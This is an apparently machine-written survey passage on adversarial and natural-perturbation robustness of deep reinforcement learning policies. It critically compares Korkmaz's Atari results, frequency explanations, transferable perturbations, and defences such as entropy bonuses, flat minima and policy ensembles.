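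$$d(s,\hat{s}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l \odot \left(y^l_{hw}-\hat{y}^l_{hw}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

Here y and ŷ are the rescaled activations for the two pictures, w_l holds the channel weights, and layer l has H_l × W_l positions. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity between photographs fairly well, but Atari frames don't look much like photographs, so the match may be worse for them.

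The probing algorithm plays through an episode, changing the true frame at each step. The policy picks its highest-rated action for the changed frame, and the game responds to that action from its true state. At the end, the algorithm returns the total reward and the average LPIPS distance. The same procedure works for optimised attacks and simple image changes, so it can compare them on both damage and visibility.

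### Damage from simple image changes

The main experiments used five Atari games and policies trained with double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate Q-values. Korkmaz tried six changes:

- Brightness and contrast: multiply every pixel by α and add β.
- Median blur: replace each pixel with the median of the pixels around it.
- Rotation: turn the frame about its centre.
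- Shift: move the frame by a pixel or two.
- Perspective: move the corners of the frame slightly, as if the viewer had moved.
- Compression artefacts: discard fine detail, as a JPEG file does.

For comparison, the paper used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to the image that changes which action the policy ranks highest. An impact of 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum.

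| Change | BankHeist, size | Impact | LPIPS | Pong, size | Impact | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | – | 0.982 | 0.066 | – | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Brightness and contrast | ×1.2, +40 | 0.966 | 0.031 | ×1.7, +40 | 1.000 | 0.219 |
| Median blur | 5 × 5 pixels | 0.979 | 0.167 | 3 × 3 pixels | 1.000 | 0.035 |
| Rotation | 1.4° | 0.997 | 0.052 | 3° | 0.990 | 0.102 |
| Shift | 1 across, 1 down | 0.985 | 0.049 | 2 across, 1 down | 1.000 | 0.246 |
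| Perspective | corners up to 1 pixel | 0.998 | 0.040 | corners up to 3 pixels | 0.996 | 0.014 |
| Compression artefacts | – | 0.980 | 0.024 | – | 0.962 | 0.251 |

Every change left the BankHeist policy with 18 points or fewer, and moving the corners of the frame by one pixel left it with one point. In JamesBond and TimePilot, all six changes did more damage on average than the Carlini–Wagner attack, though the margins in TimePilot were well within the noise. The simple changes also had a smaller LPIPS distance than the attack in 27 of the 30 change-game pairs.

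That last comparison makes the simple changes look subtler than they are relative to attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the Euclidean length of a change small, not its LPIPS distance, and its distance of 0.613 in Pong is far more than an attacker needs. PGD at one grey level is enough to ruin an ordinary Pong policy. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports LPIPS distances in Freeway of 0.0018 for PGD at one grey level, 0.0351 for a one-degree rotation and 0.0741 for a one-pixel shift. By this measure, the rotation was about 20 times as visible as the attack, and the shift about 40 times.

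Some of the changes are also large enough that a person would certainly notice them but could still play. The offsets go as low as −275, which only makes sense if pixel values run from 0 to 255. With the Pong setting, a pixel of brightness 100 becomes 210, and every pixel brighter than 126 reaches the top of the range. In Riverraid, the setting of ×2.4 and −275 turns everything darker than 115 black.

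Korkmaz says the simple changes can be made without any access to the policy. Applying them needs no access, but finding sizes that worked presumably meant watching the scores, since the sizes differ from game to game, with rotations from 1.4° in BankHeist to 5° in TimePilot. The geometric results are still striking, because a shift of one pixel in each direction leaves the whole BankHeist maze visible and almost never changes the right move.

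### The comparison with SA-DDQN and RADIAL

Korkmaz then applied the same changes, at the same sizes, to policies trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL. SA-DDQN adds SA-DQN's smoothness penalty to double DQN, and RADIAL penalises overlap between the possible Q-values of different actions. Korkmaz calls both methods adversarial training, although neither attacks the agent as it plays. The table gives the impact on each policy.

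| Change | BankHeist, ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Median blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
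| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These results do not show that ordinary training is more robust. Of the 36 entries, 32 are above 0.95, so nearly every policy collapsed under nearly every change, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The other four entries all belong to defended policies. In BankHeist, blur made the ordinary policy collapse but barely affected the SA-DDQN one. Across the 12 combinations of change and game, SA-DDQN did better than ordinary training in five, worse in four and the same in three.

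The test could hardly have distinguished the methods, because it used change sizes that had already made ordinary policies fail, and a defended policy could not do much worse. To show a difference, the changes must be small enough for at least one policy to still work.

Korkmaz therefore varied the size of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes, and found ordinary policies more robust over a wide range of settings. The case for ordinary training rests mainly on these results. The clearest example is brightness, where adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made the adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one.

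Each figure comes from ten independent runs, which may be ten episodes of one trained policy rather than ten training runs. A gap that wide is unlikely to be noise between episodes, but it could still reflect one unusual policy. The discussion of the brightness result doesn't name the game or the defence. The sweeps also left out blur, which the defended policies had handled best.

### Changes larger than the training budget

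The standard training budget is one grey level on a scale from 0 to 255, so a brightness shift of 3.1 is about three times the budget and a shift of 20 is twenty times. Geometric changes exceed it by much more. When a frame moves by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a bright object can change from the object's brightness to the background's, a difference that may be 100 levels or more. A certificate for one grey level covers none of these changes, so the policies' collapse does not contradict it.

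The brightness result is still surprising, because a uniform shift is a very simple perturbation. An adversary with a budget of 4/255 could brighten every pixel by 3.1 levels, so a policy that withstands every attack at 4/255 must also withstand that shift. Some defended policies hold up beyond their training budget, so this kind of training does not inevitably lead to a collapse just outside it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which introduced RADIAL, trained its robust policies at 1/255 and also attacked them at 3/255 and 5/255. In Li and colleagues' later test, a RADIAL policy still scored well in RoadRunner at 3/255.

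Training for a larger budget is one possible remedy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) trained policies in stages and attacked them with budgets of up to 20/255, which includes every uniform brightness shift in Korkmaz's range. In one game, apparently Freeway, three training runs of the same method had lowest scores of 11.9, 33.1 and 9.7 at 10/255. A score of 33.1 is close to perfect, so a pixel-based defence can cover moderate brightness changes, but not reliably. No realistic pixel budget would cover a one-pixel shift, because a budget of 100 levels would let an adversary erase most of the objects on the screen.

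The dispute is therefore about what "robust" should mean. Researchers adopted small pixel budgets partly as a stand-in for changes that people cannot see. Korkmaz argues that they are a poor stand-in, and that calling a policy "certified robust" is misleading if a slight change in brightness ruins it. The paper concludes that work on these defences has been misdirected from a security point of view. That goes too far, because the defences protect against attackers who can alter pixel values directly. It is fairer to criticise claims that the defences also help with ordinary sensor errors, since cameras in daily use are constantly subject to changes in light and angle but almost never to noise optimised against the policy.

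The experiments leave out an obvious comparison with a policy trained on randomly shifted, rotated and brightened frames. Both the ordinary and defended policies were trained only on frames with a fixed camera and fixed brightness. The results show that pixel-based defences don't prepare a policy for natural changes, but without that comparison they don't show that ordinary training is a good way to prepare one.

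### The frequency account

Korkmaz explains the results by the spatial frequencies of the changes. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image, like a gradual change from dark to light, and high-frequency waves vary between neighbouring pixels, like fine grain. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, the component at frequency (u, v) is

$$F(u,v) = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,\,y} s(x,y)\,\exp\left[-2\pi \mathrm{i}\left(\frac{ux}{W}+\frac{vy}{H}\right)\right]$$

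where s(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y), the sum covers every pixel, and i is the imaginary unit. At zero frequency the exponential is 1, so F(0, 0) is the average brightness. Adding 3.1 to every pixel raises F(0, 0) by 3.1 and leaves all the other components unchanged. A checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by one level leaves the average alone and adds only the highest frequency.

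The paper sums the squared magnitudes of the components in each frequency band. In Riverraid, the Carlini–Wagner attack raised this sum at high frequencies and compression lowered it there, while the brightness and perspective changes lowered it at low frequencies. Korkmaz argues that a policy trained to resist high-frequency attacks becomes more vulnerable to changes in other bands.

Research on image classifiers supports a similar idea. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial training made classifiers more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 85.66% with ordinary training and 55.29% with adversarial training. The paper proposes that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which fog and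 contrast changes disturb. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits this study and another from 2019, by Tsuzuku and Sato, with showing that ordinary classifiers were most sensitive to medium and high frequencies, while adversarially trained ones were most sensitive to low-frequency noise.

This account fits low frequencies less well. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that training on random low-frequency noise does not make classifiers robust to low-frequency changes, and can make them worse on fog. Training evidently does not just move a fixed amount of robustness from one frequency band to another.

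Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, had already looked for the pattern in Atari policies, comparing ordinary double DQN with SA-DDQN in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. For each policy, the study used the Carlini–Wagner method to find the smallest change that altered the preferred action, kept only changes below one grey level, and computed their Fourier transforms. The changes that worked on SA-DDQN policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that worked on double DQN policies.

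This supports the account only in part, because the spectrum shows where a policy is relatively weak, not how weak it is. Suppose a defence makes a policy 100 times less sensitive to fine patterns and 10 times less sensitive to broad ones. The smallest successful change will shift towards broad patterns, even though the policy has become more robust to both. The brightness sweep is better evidence that robustness actually fell, because it measured the drop in return.

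The 2021 study also reports that its attack overcame the certified defence within the certified limit, so the attack must have worked on actions that had no certificate. Sun and colleagues, who developed PA-AD, report certification rates of over 98% in BankHeist for earlier SA-DQN policies. If Korkmaz's BankHeist policy was similar, its spectrum comes from the few frames where the defence failed, and these may not be typical.

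The frequency account fits some of the 2023 results better than others. Blur removes fine detail, so a policy that relies less on fine detail should cope with it better, as SA-DDQN did in both games. RADIAL's collapse under blur in BankHeist does not fit this account. Defended policies should also have had the advantage in the sweeps of compression and rotation, which the paper classes as high-frequency changes, but ordinary policies did better there too.

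### Directions shared between frames and games

If natural changes can ruin a policy without being computed from its gradients, high-sensitivity directions may be common. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested how widely a single direction works. Korkmaz took one random frame, found a small change that altered the policy's action there, and added the same change to every frame of another episode. The other episode could come from the same game, a different game, or a policy trained in another way. Korkmaz kept the change small enough that random noise of the same Euclidean length did little harm.

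The table gives the impact on ordinary policies. Most rows use the elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini–Wagner that concentrates the change on fewer pixels.

| Source of the change | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New change for every frame | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| One frame of the same game | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
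| One frame of another game | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
| One frame of another game, Carlini–Wagner | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.966 |
| Random noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

In five of the six games, a single change computed once did more damage than a new change for every frame. In JamesBond, the single change kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, whereas the per-frame changes pushed it towards many different actions, some of them harmless. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the altered actions became the same action, and the character got stuck.

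A linear policy would behave in much the same way. Suppose each action's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with its own set of weights. Adding a small multiple of one action's weights to every frame raises that action's score by the same amount, whatever is on the screen. If the weights of different actions are not too similar, that score eventually exceeds the others as the multiple grows. A random change of the same length is nearly at right angles to all the weight vectors when there are thousands of pixels, so it hardly alters the scores. Korkmaz proves this for linear policies only, but the transfer between frames suggests that deep policies share some of the structure.

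The evidence that games share high-sensitivity directions is more mixed. The elastic-net changes transferred at least moderately to all six games. The Carlini–Wagner changes transferred strongly to RoadRunner and Pong, moderately to JamesBond, and no better than random noise to the other three. Whether a high-sensitivity direction is shared therefore depends on the direction and the game.

Changes computed from ordinary policies also worked on SA-DDQN policies. Within the same game, their impact was 1.0 in Pong, 0.758 in BankHeist and 0.397 in RoadRunner, while the impact of random noise stayed below 0.07. A change computed in CrazyClimber had an impact of 0.659 on the SA-DDQN policy for Pong. Attackers could therefore harm these defended policies without having access to them. But the experiment limited the total length of the change, not the change to each pixel, and the elastic-net attack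 tends to make large changes to few pixels. These changes may again have exceeded the budget that SA-DDQN trained for.

### Where defended policies are sensitive

The 2021 study also mapped which pixels the policies were most sensitive to. For each frame, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much Q-value the policy lost by taking the action it then preferred. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy was most sensitive to rows of pixels in a part of the screen that the agent can never reach. The SA-DDQN policy was most sensitive to a column elsewhere. In BankHeist, the two policies were sensitive to similar areas near the fuel gauge.

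The study measured how concentrated each map was by dividing the sum of its absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. If k pixels mattered equally and the rest not at all, this ratio would be √k, so squaring it gives a rough count of the pixels that matter. In Pong, the ratio was 49.8 for the ordinary policy and 1.95 for SA-DDQN, which correspond to about 2,480 and 4 pixels. In BankHeist, the counts were about 1,475 and 24. The defended policies' sensitivity was concentrated in far fewer pixels, but the ratio doesn't depend on the overall size of the losses, so it doesn't show that these policies were more fragile.

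Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the pixel-by-pixel test with gradients. For each visited state s_i, the method computes the gradient g_i along which the policy moves away from its preferred action fastest. It then finds the single direction z, of length 1, that best matches all n gradients:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{\|z\|=1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle z, g_i\rangle^2$$

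The method compares two sets of states by taking the best direction for one set and measuring how well it matches the gradients of the other, as a share of the best possible match. Two undisturbed runs of the same BankHeist policy matched at 0.84. The match with the original run was 0.31 after a brightness and contrast change, and 0.10 after blurring. A natural change therefore alters the direction the policy is most sensitive to, as well as its input. The measure is less informative in Pong, where even two undisturbed runs matched at only 0.49.

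When the study applied the method to SA-DDQN policies, their most sensitive areas were smaller than those of ordinary policies and in different places. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied more from frame to frame, with sharp peaks, which Korkmaz describes as extreme instability. But the comparison used standardised gradients, which show how far each frame departs from a policy's own usual level. A policy with very low sensitivity most of the time and a few moderate peaks would look spiky on this scale, even if an ordinary policy were more sensitive in every frame. The peaks still matter, because an adversary can wait for one before attacking.

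Another possible response is to leave the policy unchanged and detect tampered observations, as Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) do in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*. Their method takes a small step along the gradient of the policy's loss and measures how far the result departs from a straight-line prediction. An attack has usually already searched the neighbourhood of a frame for a low point, so the loss curves differently there than around an untouched frame. The method flags any frame whose departure is too many standard deviations from normal. This reasoning does not apply to a tilted camera, because no search produced the tilted image.

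### Evidence from other groups

Most of this evidence comes from one researcher, Korkmaz, who is the sole author of the 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 studies. Brown-Cohen is the only co-author in this line of work. A 2021 workshop paper by Korkmaz, *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, had already reported that adversarially trained Atari policies were more sensitive to changes ranging from brightness to rotation. The 2024 workshop paper *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe* repeats the claim more forcefully. The studies agree, but they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be, because they share an author, a group of Atari games and, mostly, the same two training methods.

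Other groups have confirmed some of these results. Sun and colleagues found that SA-DQN and RADIAL policies were much harder to attack than ordinary ones within the pixel budget, so the defences work against the attacks they were designed for. Sun, Liu and colleagues applied the rotation and shift to DP-DQN, a defence that uses an image generator to clean up observations. In Freeway, a one-degree rotation changed the policy's action on 27% of steps, compared with 3.5% for PGD at one grey level. The score was 27.2 under rotation and 30.0 under PGD. This supports the claim that simple changes can disturb a policy more than an optimised attack does, although the loss of score was small. Sun, Liu and colleagues also write that such changes can defeat SA-DQN and related defences. No one seems to have independently repeated the brightness sweep with ordinary and defended policies side by side.

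The closest thing to one is their test of SHIFT, an attack that ignores the pixel budget in a different way. SHIFT trains an image generator to produce plausible next frames, then steers it towards frames that make the policy choose a bad action. It might remove a pedestrian from a driver's view or add a car to the road in Freeway. The table shows average scores over ten runs when the attack altered every frame. Doom is a first-person shooting game, and AirSim is a driving simulator with realistic images.

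| Environment | Ordinary DQN, no attack | Ordinary DQN, attacked | SA-DQN, attacked | CAR-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.4 | 10.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 0 | 480 | 1,100 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354 | −375 | −335 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 0.9 |

The defended policies did better than ordinary DQN in Freeway and RoadRunner, worse in AirSim, and about equally badly elsewhere. The Freeway gap may overstate their advantage, because the researchers steered the attack harder against the ordinary policy. In RoadRunner the steering was equally strong, and when SHIFT could alter only a quarter of the frames, SA-DQN scored 2,820 and ordinary DQN 160. SHIFT uses the policy's own Q-values to choose each image, so it is not a natural change. But if training for a small pixel budget always made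 policies more fragile outside that budget, ordinary DQN should have beaten the defended policies more often.

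## Natural robustness across algorithms and the search among policies

Korkmaz compared ordinary and defended policies, all from one algorithm, double DQN. Other researchers have compared ordinary policies with each other and found that some withstand perturbations better than others. The better ones may still not be robust enough to rely on. A policy that keeps 10% of its return under attack is more robust than one that keeps 1%, but neither would be much use on a real robot.

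### Five algorithms under the same perturbations

*A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) extis a 2022 workshop paper of the same title. It compares five algorithms (PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC) on five MuJoCo tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Swimmer). TRPO is PPO's predecessor, and TD3 is a version of DDPG with two critics and noise in its training targets. SAC also has two critics, and it adds an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of action random. Each result is an average over six training seeds, with 100 episodes per seed.

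Most of the tests used simple perturbations that require no knowledge of the policy. Some were random, and others pushed every reading towards zero or away from it. In one version, the budget ε was a percentage of the reading, so a push towards zero turned a reading s into (1 − ε)s. A budget of 25% shrinks the reading by a quarter, 100% sets it to zero and 200% reverses its sign. Tests also applied these perturbations to actions, where a 100% push towards zero leaves a joint with no torque.

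Perturbations towards zero generally did the most damage and those away from zero the least. In HalfCheetah, damage from perturbed observations rose most steeply at budgets below 10%. It levelled off by about 100%, probably because setting every reading to zero already removes all the information the policy receives. Damage from perturbed actions grew slowly at first and kept growing up to a budget of 200%, although Ant accounted for much of the later growth.

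The researchers also ran three attacks that use the policy's gradients. FGSM and a 25-step PGD changed the observations, and a myopic action-space attack changed the actions in the direction that most lowered the estimated reward.

| Algorithm | Simple perturbations | Gradient attacks on observations | Gradient attack on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | one of the two most robust | one of the two most sensitive | typical |
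| SAC | one of the two most robust | typical | much the most sensitive |
| PPO | intermediate | typical | typical |
| TRPO | most sensitive if Ant is left out | typical | typical |
| DDPG | most sensitive overall | one of the two most sensitive | typical |

Liu, Lee and Sarkar rank TD3 as the most robust algorithm overall, but the ranking depends heavily on the attack. The two algorithms most robust to simple perturbations were each seriously vulnerable to a gradient-based attack. The score also adds up percentage changes in return, which gives a lot of weight to the Ant task, where those changes were largest. At small budgets, the attack on actions appeared to raise TD3's return by almost 100%, but this effect vanished when Ant was excluded.

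The study supports the claim that ordinary policies differ in robustness, but it does not show that the best of them are safe, because none of its attacks was a learned adversary. Ordinary SAC policies collapsed on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant under Nakanishi and colleagues' attacks, which included learned adversaries. Their SAC policy for Hopper kept at least 93% of its return and is the best example of an undefended policy that withstands strong attack.

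### Entropy bonuses

Liu, Lee and Sarkar suggest that SAC and TD3 gain robustness from their paired critics, which reduce overestimated Q-values, and from the randomness that both algorithms add during training. They did not test this explanation, for instance by removing one feature at a time. TD3 adds noise to the action in the critic's target, which makes the critic's values smoother across similar actions. Nothing in the algorithm makes the policy choose similar actions for similar observations, so TD3's weakness against FGSM and PGD is not surprising.

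The case for entropy has a proof behind it. Eysenbach and Levine (2022), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, showed that training with an entropy bonus maximises a lower bound on return under certain changes to the rewards or the dynamics. A single decision among n actions shows why this works for rewards. Suppose an adversary replaces each reward r(a) with r̃(a), and the average of exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) over the actions may not exceed 1. To lower the reward of one action, the adversary then has to raise another's. The lowest expected reward it can impose on a policy π is

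$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + H(\pi) - \log n$$

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Since log n is a constant, the policy that does best against this adversary is the one that maximises reward plus entropy. If two actions are each worth 1, a policy that always takes the same one can lose up to log 2, or about 0.69. A policy that tosses a coin loses nothing.

This adversary knows the policy and changes what the actions are worth, but the agent still sees the true state. An observation attack changes the state the agent sees, which can shift the whole distribution over actions, and sampling around the wrong torque is no better than applying it directly. The theorem therefore does not apply to the usual MuJoCo attacks, and SAC's collapse on HalfCheetah and Ant shows that an entropy bonus is not enough to protect against them.

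### Noise in the weights and flat regions

Another proposal is that robust policies lie in flat regions, where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the return. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, trained policies with a method that should favour such regions. Langevin dynamics adds random noise ξ to every gradient step:

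$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\,\xi$$

Here J is the expected return, η is the step size and σ sets the amount of noise. With small steps and enough time, the weights visit each setting θ with a probability proportional to exp(J(θ)/λ), where λ = σ². Suppose one plateau has height 100 and width 1, and another has height 99 and width 10. With λ = 1, the weights are on the wider plateau 79% of the time, even though it is lower.

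The researchers designed the method for training against an adversary that blends its own action into the agent's. They also ran it without the adversary, which left ordinary DDPG with noise in the actor's updates and required no extra computation. They then changed the mass or friction of the simulated robots. They report that, across eight MuJoCo tasks and five seeds, the noisy version did at least as well as DDPG policies that a standard optimiser had trained against the adversary.

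That robustness came from a training objective without a defence, but the comparison was not quite even. For each task, Kamalaruban and colleagues picked the best of 24 noise settings for their own DDPG method and the best of six for each alternative. The tests also changed the robot's body, not its observations, so they provide little evidence about sensor attacks.

Flatness may not explain the result either. The noise σ was never more than 0.01, which makes λ at most 0.0001. With λ that small, the weights in the two-plateau example would spend practically all their time on the narrow plateau. The noise also shrank during training, to less than 1% of its starting size after 100,000 updates. A simpler possibility is that noisy weights made the agent try a wider range of behaviour early on.

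Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested flatness more directly by combining PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose close neighbours also perform well. They argue that a small change to the weights changes the actions, so a policy that keeps its return under small weight changes should also keep it when its actions are changed. Robustness to changed actions in turn gives some protection against changes in dynamics and rewards. They found these benefits experimentally in several environments.

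It is less clear how far flatness protects against false observations. A network's first layer multiplies the observation s by a matrix W, so a perturbation δ has the same effect as adding the matrix

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\, s^\top}{\|s\|^2}$$

to W and leaving s alone. For a single state, an observation attack is therefore equivalent to a change in the weights. But the equivalent change is different in every state, and the adversary can choose a new one at every step. Flatness covers only one change to the weights that stays fixed for the whole episode. Sharpness-aware minimisation is also not entirely free of adversaries, since it looks for the worst nearby weights before each update.

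### Robust classifiers or misleading gradients

Reinforcement learning might produce more robust networks than supervised learning. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this on image classifiers. The network receives an image, chooses a label, and earns a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. During training, it picks a random label half the time. It needed 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for supervised learning.

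The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, and its strongest gradient method adjusts its own step size. The Square attack changes random square patches of the image without using gradients.

| Test | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, Euclidean budget 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 13.4% | 15.8% |
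| AutoAttack, gradient method | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD images made for the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The last row shows that the large apparent gain in the second row is not real robustness. The images in the last row stayed within the same Euclidean budget of 7.0 and cut the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning to 8.3%, so its worst-case accuracy at that budget is at most 8.3%. For most of the images that the network got right under direct PGD, successful perturbations existed that PGD failed to find.

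The budget is another reason for suspicion. A Euclidean change of 7.0, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, is about 32 grey levels per value. Accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 69.1% as the budget rose from 0.5 to 2.0. With a real defence, accuracy should fall steadily as the budget grows, and a plateau like this usually means that the attack is failing to find perturbations that would work.

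Zou and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. When they attacked the supervised network with PGD, each gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the last (cosine similarity about 0.8). For the other network the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled each other. Its gradients were also about a sixth as large. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had warned in 2018 that such obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security.

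The supervised network kept 15.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 5.0% under PGD, so AutoAttack was not clearly the harsher test here, and the two tests probably differed in more than the search method. This does not affect the last row, which used the same kind of PGD attack and the same budget.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a gain that survived the Square attack, with accuracy of 32.4% compared with 19.6% for supervised adversarial training. However, this gain came from a defence rather than from natural robustness. On CIFAR-100, the advantage was small and disappeared under one of AutoAttack's gradient methods.

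These experiments show how a test of natural robustness can go wrong, since an ordinary policy that withstands FGSM or PGD may only have gradients that are hard to follow. The gradient attacks in the comparison of five algorithms cannot rule this out. Learned adversaries such as SA-RL can help check for it because they need no gradients from the policy. The experiments do not show how policies for games or robots behave, because classifying a picture is a one-step task.

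### Several solutions to one task

In Korkmaz's work, the policy manifold is the surface of one trained policy's outputs. The phrase can also mean the space of all possible policies, and exploring the manifold then means searching for one or more policies with the right properties. One such search needs no adversary, but two others use attacks to train the policies or to choose between them.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, compare the search without an adversary to learning several paths through a forest. A walker who knows only the shortest path is stuck when a tree falls across it, but one who remembers a slightly longer path can switch. Their algorithm, SMERL, trains one network to behave in several ways, depending on an extra input z that stays fixed for an episode. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states the agent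 visits. The agent's reward at each step is

$$r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[R \ge R^* - \varepsilon\right]\left(\log q(z\,|\,s) - \log p(z)\right)$$

where q is the discriminator's estimate and p(z) is the chance of drawing that z. With five equally likely values, a state from which the discriminator is 80% sure of the right one earns a bonus of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, multiplied by α. A state that gives no clue earns nothing. The bonus applies only if the episode's return R comes within ε of R\*, the best return of an ordinary SAC agent, so the agent cannot profit from being different but useless.

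At test time, a SMERL agent tries each behaviour for one episode in the changed environment and keeps the best. The changes were an obstacle in the robot's way, a force applied to a joint, or the loss of some of the motors. Kumar and colleagues report that SMERL performed better under these changes than earlier standard and robust methods, although it trained in a single unchanged environment.

SMERL's theory covers changed environments where the best policy would also do nearly as well in the original environment and follow the same course there. A blocked path with a good detour fits this description. An attack on observations usually does not, because the path is still clear and the agent is misreading its position. All of SMERL's behaviours read the same sensors, and training does not make any of them less sensitive to a false reading, so they may fail together.

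### Choosing among policies at test time

*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a set of policies to observation attacks. Training a policy for the worst attack often lowers its return when the attack is weak or absent. The paper's method, PROTECTED, keeps several policies and learns during use which one suits the current attacker.

A good set of policies should contain none that the others make redundant. Suppose policy A earns 100 without an attack and 20 with one, while policy B earns 40 without an attack and 80 with one. A policy that earns 60 and 45 is dominated, because tossing a coin between A and B before each episode earns 70 and 50 on average. A policy that earns 65 and 60 is not dominated, because no mixture of A and B does as well in both cases. It is also the best choice if the attacker is active in half of the episodes, since it averages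 62.5 while A and B each average 60.

PROTECTED builds its set one policy at a time. To add a policy, it repeats three steps:

1. Find which policy already in the set does best against the current attacker.
2. Change the attacker, using SA-RL or PA-AD, to widen the new policy's lead over that one.
3. Train the new policy with PPO to earn more against this attacker.

The attacker here looks for situations that the existing policies handle badly and the new one could handle well, rather than for the worst case. Training still uses a learned adversary and takes about twice as long as PA-ATLA or WocaR.

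During use, the agent draws a policy π at random before each episode, with probability ω(π). If the policy earns a return R, its running total goes up by R/ω(π), and the chance of drawing a policy grows exponentially with its total. Dividing by ω(π) makes up for some policies running less often. For example, a policy with a 10% chance of running that earns 300 adds 3,000 to its total.

This rule comes with a guarantee. With K policies and T episodes of H steps, and rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall per episode compared with the best policy in the set is at most

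$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}$$

For K = 5 and T = 800, this is 20% of the highest possible return. The guarantee holds even if the attacker keeps changing, but it compares the agent only with the policies in its own set. Liu, Deng and colleagues proved that a good set may have to be very large. In one problem with two states and two actions, any set with fewer than 2^H policies, where H is the number of steps, leaves a gap of at least a quarter against some attacker, so avoiding that gap over ten steps takes at least 1,024 policies.

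The MuJoCo tasks were much easier. The main results used five policies, but three or fewer were enough to beat the earlier methods under the PA-AD attack. WocaR was the best of the three earlier defences in the comparison. "Worst" is the lowest return under random noise and the RS, SA-RL and PA-AD attacks.

| Task | WocaR, clean | WocaR, worst | PROTECTED, clean | PROTECTED, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
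| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,390 | 3,652 | 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
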